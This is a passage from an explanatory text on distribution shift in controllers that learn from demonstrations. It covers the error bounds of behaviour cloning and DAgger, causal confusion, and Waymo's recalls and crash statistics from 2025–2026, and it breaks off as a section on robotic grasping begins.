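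The reply is less convincing for Waterbirds and for Shah and colleagues' unreliable simple cue, because a rule based on the intended cue would have scored better on the training distribution, and the training data included the examples needed to learn it. Oh and colleagues' infrared network also did worse on ordinary test images than it could have, given the information in its training data. In these cases the training procedure is at least partly at fault.

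Balancing the data may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can do harm even when every group is equally common and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the network to learn than others.

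## Why do small errors grow when a network controls a machine?

A network that steers a car affects its own next input, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't change which photograph it receives next. If the steering network turns the wheel slightly too far, the next camera frame comes from a little nearer the kerb, and the network has to steer from there. Its deployment distribution depends partly on its own actions, so it can differ from the training distribution even on the road where engineers recorded the training data.

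The simplest way to train such a network is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, and store each camera frame with the action the expert took at that moment. The network then learns to predict the action from the frame, much as a classifier learns to predict a label. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea back to 1964.

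A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few frames taken near the kerb and few examples of steering away from it. Once the car has drifted there, the network's input is unfamiliar, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and the car may drift further. The network's own actions change which positions the car reaches but not the right action in each one, so they cause a covariate shift.

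### The cost of a first mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it isn't. Suppose also that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the network acts differently from the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets. Then the network's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

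A short argument gives this result. Until its first mistake, the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert could have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the network's error rate at that step of the expert's runs. We know nothing about what the network does afterwards, so we assume the worst, a cost of 1 at that step and every later one:

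$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon$$

The last step holds because $\epsilon$ is the average of the $\epsilon_t$.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is $100^2\times0.001=10$ steps, or a tenth of the run. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the total would be $100\times0.001=0.1$ steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the limit to 40 steps, but raises this total only to 0.2.

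The network loses an average of 10 steps per run only if all its mistakes fall on the first step. It then goes wrong at the start of 10% of its runs and loses all 100 steps of each. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the steps, the average is 5.05. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction with an exact formula, which gives about 4.7 mistakes for these numbers. The formula fits a process in which one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it.

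The quadratic growth can happen, but only if the network can't recover from its errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes it this way and adds that the extra cost can never exceed $T$. At an error rate of 0.001, the bound reaches that ceiling at 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving at ten decisions a second. Beyond that point, the bound does not rule out complete failure. Many real steering errors are small and easy to correct, so a cloned controller can do much better than the bound.

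### Letting the network drive while the expert corrects it

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in the situations that the network's mistakes lead to, which the expert never reaches when driving. In the first round, the expert drives and the network trains on the recording. In each later round, the network drives, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The network then trains again on these answers and all the earlier data. In a variant, the expert takes over the controls for part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first network doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

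For the guarantee, let $\epsilon$ now be the network's error rate in situations it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The network makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average, so the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If each mistake adds at most two steps to the cost, this bound is 0.2 in the earlier example. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a network with a low error rate of this kind if some network of the same design could do well on all the collected data. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the length of the task.

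If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. The new $\epsilon$ may also be higher than the old one, because the network now has to learn both ordinary driving and recovery.

The team tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person steered, and a simple linear controller learned to copy them, setting the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. With plain cloning, extra laps from the expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. DAgger added one lap per round, about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert in that game always jumped from some distance away, so the data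 didn't show how to escape when right beside an obstacle. The controller trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck after reaching those positions in earlier rounds.

These controllers were much simpler than a modern neural network, and they drove the kart on the same track they had trained on. The experiment therefore shows that DAgger helps a controller recover from its own mistakes, but not whether it helps on new tracks.

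The main burden is the expert's time. Fifteen rounds on the kart track required about 15,000 steering labels, or 50 minutes at five a second, which is manageable for a game. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers for a toy car climbing a hill and tens of thousands for a simulated one-legged robot. On a public road, the network would have to make dangerous mistakes before an expert could correct them. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained network reaches.

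### When cloning is enough

Behaviour cloning has remained popular despite the quadratic bound, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, offer a partial explanation. They prove that its shortfall need not grow with the length of the task under these conditions:

- Some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert exactly.
- The network uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all do in practice.
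- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which is $\log(1/p)$ when the network gives probability $p$ to the action the expert took.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The total score for a run can't exceed some fixed number $R$, however long the run is.

If a run can earn up to 1 point per step, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much better than $T^2$.

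The proof counts whole runs, so let $p$ now be the share of runs in which the network departs from the expert at least once. A run with no departure loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$, so the average shortfall is at most $pR$. In our example, $p$ is at most $100\times0.001=0.1$ and $R$ is 100, so the bound is again 10. Both papers give the same limit on the harm a given error rate can do.

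They differ because Foster and colleagues also ask how many demonstrations it takes to make $p$ small. In the simplest case, each candidate controller always acts the same way in a given situation. A candidate that departs from the expert in a tenth of all runs then has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of matching the expert throughout 100 demonstrations. This probability doesn't depend on the number of steps in each demonstration. The logarithmic loss extends this reasoning to networks that output probabilities.

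Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning across all classes of controllers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already reached a similar worst-case conclusion.

Foster and colleagues used a neural network as the expert and gave the imitator the same design, so the first condition held automatically. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator noticeably worse. When the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order, longer series required a more complex expert, and the imitator fell further short of it.

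Human drivers probably break two of the conditions. They don't always do the same thing in the same situation. When every step counts towards the score, this variation can make the number of demonstrations needed grow with $T^2$, even with interactive help. Drivers also use sounds and memories that a camera network may not receive, in which case no setting of its weights would copy them exactly. Some error then remains however much data engineers collect, and the resulting loss in score can again grow with $T^2$. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this kind of imperfect copying and uses interactive training so that the learner can train on situations it reaches itself.

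*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) gives an example of the memory problem. Park and Levine wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm much as people do, following a smooth plan chosen in advance. Networks that received only the current situation and chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with a practically unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations from these programs. Networks that chose 25 actions at once, half a second of movement, did much better. One possible reason is that they make fewer decisions and so have fewer chances to err. Another is that the right action depends on a plan that the current situation doesn't reveal. When the programs chose a new plan at every step, the gap shrank but did not close, so both explanations may be partly right.

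### Braking because the brake light is on

A controller's actions can also create shortcuts. De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The team calls this causal misidentification, now better known as *causal confusion*, because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause.

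Suppose a recording lasts a minute, with ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once for three seconds. A network that brakes whenever the brake light is on is right on 99.7% of the 600 frames. It is wrong on only two, the one where braking begins and the one where it ends. When that network drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

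The team also ran experiments with the same structure as the dashboard illustration. In five simple control tasks, including the Atari game Pong, they gave the network its own previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games this was a small number printed on the screen. Networks without the number approached the expert's score as the demonstrations increased. Networks with it needed far more demonstrations or never caught up, although both kinds predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the network with the number had a lower loss on held-out data but scored worse when it played.

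The researchers planted that cue, so we can't use these results to estimate how often causal confusion happens by itself. They also reprint a result that is closer to practice, from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with or without a record of the car's recent positions. An engineer might reasonably include such a record.

| | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
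|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 (±1.79) | 6.49 (±5.72) |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 (±0.78) | 3.38 (±2.55) |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The collision counts vary a lot, but it did worse on all three driving measures. Causal confusion is a likely explanation, since past positions reveal past actions, though adding inputs also creates more ways for a situation to be unfamiliar. Park and Levine found the same pattern on their simulated arm with unlimited fresh data, which rules out overfitting there. They regard both explanations as open.

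De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and keep the inputs that go with high scores. On the two simplest tasks, this method identified the right inputs within tens of trial runs. The method needs either trial runs or an expert who will answer questions, because the recordings alone aren't enough to separate causes from effects. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where the human expert was looking to guide what the network learns.

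### More hours on the same roads

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test whether recording more driving could fix these faults. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations by a program with full knowledge of the simulated town. A test drive counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a serious collision.

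Ten hours gave the best results in most scenarios, particularly in dense traffic and in unfamiliar weather or a new town. Even then, in dense traffic, the network completed 42% of its drives in the training town and 24% when the town and weather were both new. On empty roads, it completed 97% and 90%.

As the hours of training data increased, so did the share of drives in which the car stopped and then failed to move off, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always standing still at the next, for instance at a red light. The network received the car's speed as an input and tended to learn that a speed of zero means no throttle. As a partial remedy, the team had the network also estimate the speed from the camera image, so that it would rely less on the speed input. The success rate in an empty new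 town rose from 66% to 90%, but in a new town with regular traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%.

The team's explanation is that extra hours of data add more routine driving than variety. All the training data came from one town with 2.9 km of road, so 100 hours must have covered the same streets hundreds of times. Chance may also have affected the results. The team trained four networks for each amount of data, and they estimate that changing only the random seed could alter the success rate in dense traffic by about 40%. In one pair of networks with different seeds, the first tended to run into the car ahead and the second tended to stop for no reason.

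Park and Levine later reproduced the effect under tighter control. On two simulated tasks, networks trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than networks trained on 10,000. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it also appeared in networks four times as large. Every demonstration came from the same distribution, so biased data can't explain the result. Park and Levine suggest that a network that overfits a small data set may follow the nearest recorded movement closely and so stay near familiar situations, but they consider the question unsettled. Neither experiment added new towns or new tasks, so both are evidence only about collecting more of the same kind of data.

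### Testing on recordings and testing at the wheel

The easiest way to test a driving network is to play it a recorded drive and compare its action with the human driver's at every frame. This is an *open-loop* test, because the network's action has no effect on the next frame. In a *closed-loop* test, the network drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect the frames that follow.

An open-loop test evaluates the network on situations the expert encountered, so it measures the $\epsilon$ in Ross and Bagnell's bound but leaves out the factor of $T^2$. Misleading cues also remain reliable in the test. For example, the brake light comes on at the right times in every recording because a person was braking.

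Averaging over frames also hides whether errors accumulate. Suppose one controller always drifts 1 cm too far left per frame, while another errs by 2 cm, alternately left and right. In an open-loop test, the first has half the average error, because each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it. If the controllers drive at ten frames a second with no correction, the first car is a metre off course after ten seconds, while the second never strays more than 2 cm. An open-loop test can also penalise a good decision, such as passing a parked van a little earlier than the human did.

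Two networks with equal open-loop scores can still perform differently when they control a machine. Park and Levine trained networks on the same information and changed only the scale of the input numbers, for example by multiplying positions by ten. The networks had almost the same errors on held-out demonstrations, but their success rates differed substantially. A better guide to success was how much each network's actions differed from the demonstrator program's in the situations the network itself reached. Measuring this requires data close to what DAgger collects for training, and an expert who can answer on demand.

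Closed-loop tests in a simulator are safe and repeatable in principle, although Codevilla and colleagues got noticeably different results when they repeated a test in the CARLA simulator. A simulator's images and traffic also differ from those on real roads, so a network that drives well in a simulator still has to pass a test outside it.

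## What have self-driving cars done in situations they were not prepared for?

Self-driving cars encounter situations on public roads that nobody programmed into a simulator, such as a flooded street or a police officer directing traffic by hand. These are unlikely on any one trip, but a large fleet encounters them regularly. Since 2025, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has filed several recalls after its cars handled such situations badly. The filings describe in unusual detail how a driving system fails, but also show that unfamiliar inputs are only one of the causes.

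### How often a fleet meets rare events

Suppose an odd situation comes up once every 10 million miles of driving. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 770 years. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At that rate, the fleet would meet the situation about every five weeks. At six million miles a week, it would do so about every 12 days.

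There are also many kinds of odd situation. Imagine 1,000 of them, each occurring once in a billion miles. Together they turn up once in a million miles, or twice a week for a fleet that drives two million. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. The probability that a particular kind has still not occurred after that distance is

$$e^{-100\text{ million}/1\text{ billion}}=e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$$

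So about nine in ten of the next week's odd situations would be of a kind that the fleet had never met. Collecting another 100 million miles would only lower that share to 82%. (The number of kinds and their frequency are invented, but any long list of very rare events behaves like this.)

Self-driving cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same error at the same place until somebody changes the software or keeps the cars away. Human drivers differ, so one person's error at a confusing junction is weak evidence that the next person will make it.

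### The Uber crash of 2018

In the best-known early case, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The case resembles that of the pedestrian detector that has trouble recognising people pushing bicycles across dark roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, published its report in 2019.

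The sensors on Uber's self-driving car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It did not predict the collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then a feature meant to prevent unnecessary braking delayed its response by another second.

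According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the safety driver was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety procedures. A network that recognised Herzberg correctly, software that could track a moving object without identifying it, or an attentive driver might have prevented the crash.

### School buses and a software update

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then set off again too early. In one case NHTSA describes, a car with no safety operator aboard stopped for a bus, drove around the front of it near children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

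Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Manufacturers write these reports and submit them to the regulator, so the stated causes are Waymo's own account. A recall here usually means a software update, since Waymo owns the cars and doesn't need to call them back to a garage.

Waymo's cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and moved the car to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it installed new software that gave higher priority to staying stopped, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles.

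The distribution shift may have happened inside the car rather than in its surroundings, since school buses had not become less familiar. The part that chooses the car's movements receives predictions from another part. The August release changed those predictions, and a priority rule that had worked with the old ones then produced the wrong action. Hodge and colleagues give a similar example, in which a module supplies temperatures in Celsius to a system built for Fahrenheit, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to show how similar the two cases are.

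The update may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

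"Most" is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it finished the update. If NHTSA's count ran until the agency opened its query, it covered more than 50 weeks after the update. In that case, the update could have cut the weekly number of incidents by 80% and most of them would still have come after it.

Human error may also have contributed to some of the later incidents. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. In one January incident, a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote human agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. If that account is right, the mistaken answer came from a person, though a better network might not have needed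 to ask for help.

### Flooded roads and the limits of a design domain

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car off the road.

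Here the system detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo didn't explain in its filing why the car only slowed. The software may have given too much weight to the dangers of stopping on a fast road, but this is a guess.

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its system's operational design domain to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This first remedy used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, but did not change how the cars responded to water. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Texas Public Radio reports that by October Waymo said it had fixed the flooding problem.

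Restricting a design domain changes the deployment distribution $Q$ but not the system $f$. If floods cause a large share of the errors, avoiding floods can reduce $R_Q$ quickly without new training. However, the restriction makes the taxi service less useful, and it only works if somebody can predict where the excluded conditions will occur.

Rain forecasts and maps of low-lying roads give only partial warning of floods. Waymo suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car may also encounter conditions its design domain excludes mid-trip, when a dry road floods or a clear lane closes. It then needs to recognise the change and get to safety, so a design domain can't entirely replace good recognition.

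### Freeway construction as an unplanned transfer test

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway trips in its driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News. The following spring, some of the cars drove into construction zones. Waymo lists the cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

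Waymo says its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closures. It says the system in the Bay Area gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a construction zone near San Francisco in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite the signs and lights.

Waymo stopped freeway trips again and prepared new software. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, without waiting for confirmation. Waymo also expanded the help available from remote staff. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

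The cars then met new closures, which in effect tested how well the system's update generalized. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents. On 6 November, the company narrowed its approved operating conditions so that the cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report.

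Another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still developing a remedy, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day.

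There were 13 incidents in the 38 days before the update and 11 in the 40 days after it, but these counts don't show whether the update helped. Comparing error rates requires the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, including those they handled correctly, and the filings don't include it. Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period. By the second, it had more cars and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin, so the cars probably encountered more closures. The update could have lowered the error rate per closure even though the number of incidents hardly changed.

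The 13 spring incidents also happened on only three days, seven of them on a single day. One badly marked closure could account for several of them, so they are far from 13 independent tests, just as thousands of tissue samples from one hospital are weak evidence about other hospitals. A single closure could also account for the three cars on 9 November.

Even so, the autumn incidents are good evidence that the update did not generalise to all the closures it needed to cover. A ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of patrol cars look different, but each can mean that a lane is closed. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which summarises the new filing, cars had failed to identify closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Image networks trained on one kind of blur had similar difficulty with other kinds. The parallel is only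 suggestive, because Waymo has not made public whether it retrained a network on the spring closures or mostly changed the planning software.

California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Testing the cars on the closures that led to the update would be like testing a network on its training examples. A more convincing test would use closures in other places, with different markings, that Waymo's engineers had not seen while preparing the new software, and would count how many the cars handled correctly.

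### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, 26E087, about officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a car obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

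The system had recognised the signal correctly but stopped treating it as an instruction once the officer was out of view. A person would remember being told to wait. The right action depended on something that had happened earlier, and Park and Levine's robot-arm networks had the same difficulty when they received only the current situation. Training on more pictures of police officers would not be enough to correct this. The system also has to carry the instruction forward in time, and either learn from examples in which the officer disappears for a while or follow a rule that covers such cases.

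### When every traffic light goes out

In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop at dark signals and take turns with other traffic. Many cars instead stayed where they were, as they do when a situation is unclear, and asked for remote help. The support staff could not handle all the requests. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising an investigation by Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. About 60 cars had to be moved by hand, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

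A single dark traffic light is rare but manageable. The blackout caused many at once. To use invented numbers, if 1% of a fleet of 1,000 cars needs help at any moment, ten remote workers can each help one car. If 20% need help, the same ten workers have 200 requests to handle. The service would then break down even if every car recognised dark lights as well as it had the day before.

One stopped car is often a minor nuisance, but hundreds can block emergency vehicles responding to the original problem, so stopping is not always a dependable safety measure. Methods that detect novel scenes and make a planner more cautious still need a good cautious action for the planner to choose.

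### Which failures were distribution shift?

The word "unfamiliar" fits nearly all these situations in everyday speech, but Waymo gives different causes for them.

| Situation | Waymo's stated cause | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A new prediction method made the system calculate that the car was blocking the bus | Software change and wrong priority |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The system detected the water, but the car only slowed | Wrong response |
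| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | The system did not recognise the closures | Recognition |
| Coned lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | The system did not recognise the zone, put other hazards first, or both | Recognition or wrong priority |
| Hidden police officer, May 2026 | The system did not keep following the signal | Memory of an earlier instruction |

To show that distribution shift in the strict sense caused a failure, outsiders would have to know how often the situation appeared in the training data, how often it occurs on the road, and whether a system trained on more such cases would have handled it. Waymo's training data are private. Networks also make errors on cases drawn from their own training distribution, so a missed sign does not prove a shift.

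The Phoenix closures are the strongest candidate for a subpopulation shift. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles before it opened freeways to passengers, so its driving record probably contained far more ordinary streets than freeway ramps under construction. Moving to freeways would then have changed the proportions. The autumn closures may be another example. The flood is harder to classify. The perception software handled it, but if a network had also learned how to respond, a lack of flooded roads in its training data could explain the poor choice.

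The school-bus fault is the clearest case of a failure with a different cause, because the cars' behavior changed when Waymo changed the software. The filing doesn't cite unusual buses, missing training examples, or causal confusion like that in the brake-light example as causes.

A driving system has several parts that can fail separately. Some software identifies objects, some predicts their movements, and some chooses what the car does, often with a mixture of trained networks and hand-written rules. Maps, operating restrictions and remote staff also affect the result. A transfer test of the vision network alone could have exposed the problem in Phoenix, but it would have missed the school-bus fault. It would also have missed the failure in the flood, because the system did detect the water.

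### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo says its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse than human drivers do, according to Scripps News. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes earlier company figures of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo also claims to be 13 times safer for crashes that involve pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

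In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared the crashes per mile of the company's cars over 56.7 million miles with a human benchmark, which they estimated from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same cities. They used surface streets for both and weighted the benchmark toward the areas where Waymo drove most. This is much fairer than a comparison with the national average, which would include drunk drivers on rural highways and roads that Waymo never uses.

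The comparison calls for caution because Waymo both runs the cars and does the calculation, but outsiders can check part of the work because federal rules require the company to report crashes. According to *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, a Los Angeles Times analysis of the federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

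Operating restrictions complicate the comparison with human drivers. If Waymo withdraws its cars when a road may flood, they drive fewer miles in dangerous weather, while many people keep driving. To compare skill alone, the human benchmark would need to exclude the same conditions. A comparison on surface streets also can't establish how safe the cars are on freeways.

Deaths are also too rare to compare well. The United States has recently averaged roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about two deaths would be expected in 170 million miles, but the actual count could easily be zero or five by chance. Serious injuries are more frequent, so the evidence on them is stronger.

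The reduction in injury crashes is too large to be explained by modest errors in the benchmark. If the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, a claimed 95% reduction would still be 90%. The statistics are good evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers would on the kinds of trips the cars have mostly made.

Tesla's record is harder to judge. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they launched in Austin in mid-2025. But Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, so most of these vehicles have had little time to encounter rare situations. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin. The investigation is not evidence of a defect, and the newspaper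 does not say what prompted it.

### A low average with repeated odd failures

Human drivers cause many crashes in ordinary conditions because they are tired, drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. A computer has none of these problems, so it can avoid many of these crashes, but it can still do badly in a situation that most people would find easy.

Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet has one. That is a 95% reduction. Now suppose that the fleet also starts entering closed lanes once every million miles, and that one entry in a hundred ends in a serious crash. This adds one crash per 100 million miles:

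$$1+100\times\frac{1}{100}=2$$

In an example with invented crash figures, a fleet's rate of serious crashes has doubled but is still 90% lower than the human rate. The example's frequency of closed-lane entries is close to one per million miles, which is about what 11 incidents in 40 days would mean for a fleet driving two million miles a week. Waymo's fleet has probably driven more than that per week since.

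The absence of collisions in those 11 incidents is only weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a one-in-five chance of a collision, all 11 would still end safely about 9% of the time, since $0.8^{11}\approx0.09$. That calculation treats the incidents as independent, but the three on 9 November probably were not, which makes the evidence even weaker.

Crash counts also leave out most of the odd behaviour. Scripps News reports that CNN found hundreds of incidents in June in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into crime scenes, made other dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle easily. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated and said that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. Both descriptions can be accurate. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so hundreds of incidents would be well under 1%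 of trips even if they had all happened in a single week.

Some serious incidents involve nothing especially unusual. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car hit the child, who suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Children run out near schools often enough that drivers expect it, so the important questions are whether the car was going slowly enough and whether it braked soon enough.

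The average crash rate also doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. Waymo's cars rarely hit other cars at junctions, but that does little to protect a construction worker behind a row of cones. *WILDS* scores models by their worst domain for much the same reason. The average is useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a trip across town, but a regulator deciding whether the cars may drive past roadworks needs the error rate at roadworks.

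## How well do robots grasp objects and work in places they have not seen?

Robot arms are easier to study than self-driving cars, because researchers can repeat a grasp hundreds of times and change one thing about the scene. Several teams have done this since 2016, and their robots usually handled new objects of a familiar kind but had much more trouble when the camera, the gripper or the room changed.

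### What a grasping network predicts

In a common design, the network rates movements that another program proposes. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, trained a network that takes a camera image $I$ and a proposed movement $v$ of the gripper and outputs a probability:

$$g(I,v)=\Pr(\text{the gripper holds an object after moving by } v \text{ and closing})$$

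To choose a movement, the program draws 64 candidates at random and keeps the six with the highest ratings. It then draws 64 more from a bell curve fitted to those six. After three rounds, it sends the best movement to the robot, takes a new picture and repeats the process, two to five times a second. The fingers close once the network rates closing them where they are at least 90% as highly as the best movement.

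The object's shape and material, the clutter around it, the lighting, the camera position, the table height, and the gripper can all differ between training and use. New lighting changes the picture but not the grip that works. Moving the camera can cause a worse problem, because an object that appears at the same point in the picture now lies at a different place on the table, so the movement the network learned for that picture is wrong. The network can still succeed if it has learned to compare the positions of the object and the gripper, which are both in view.

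### 800,000 attempts with real robots

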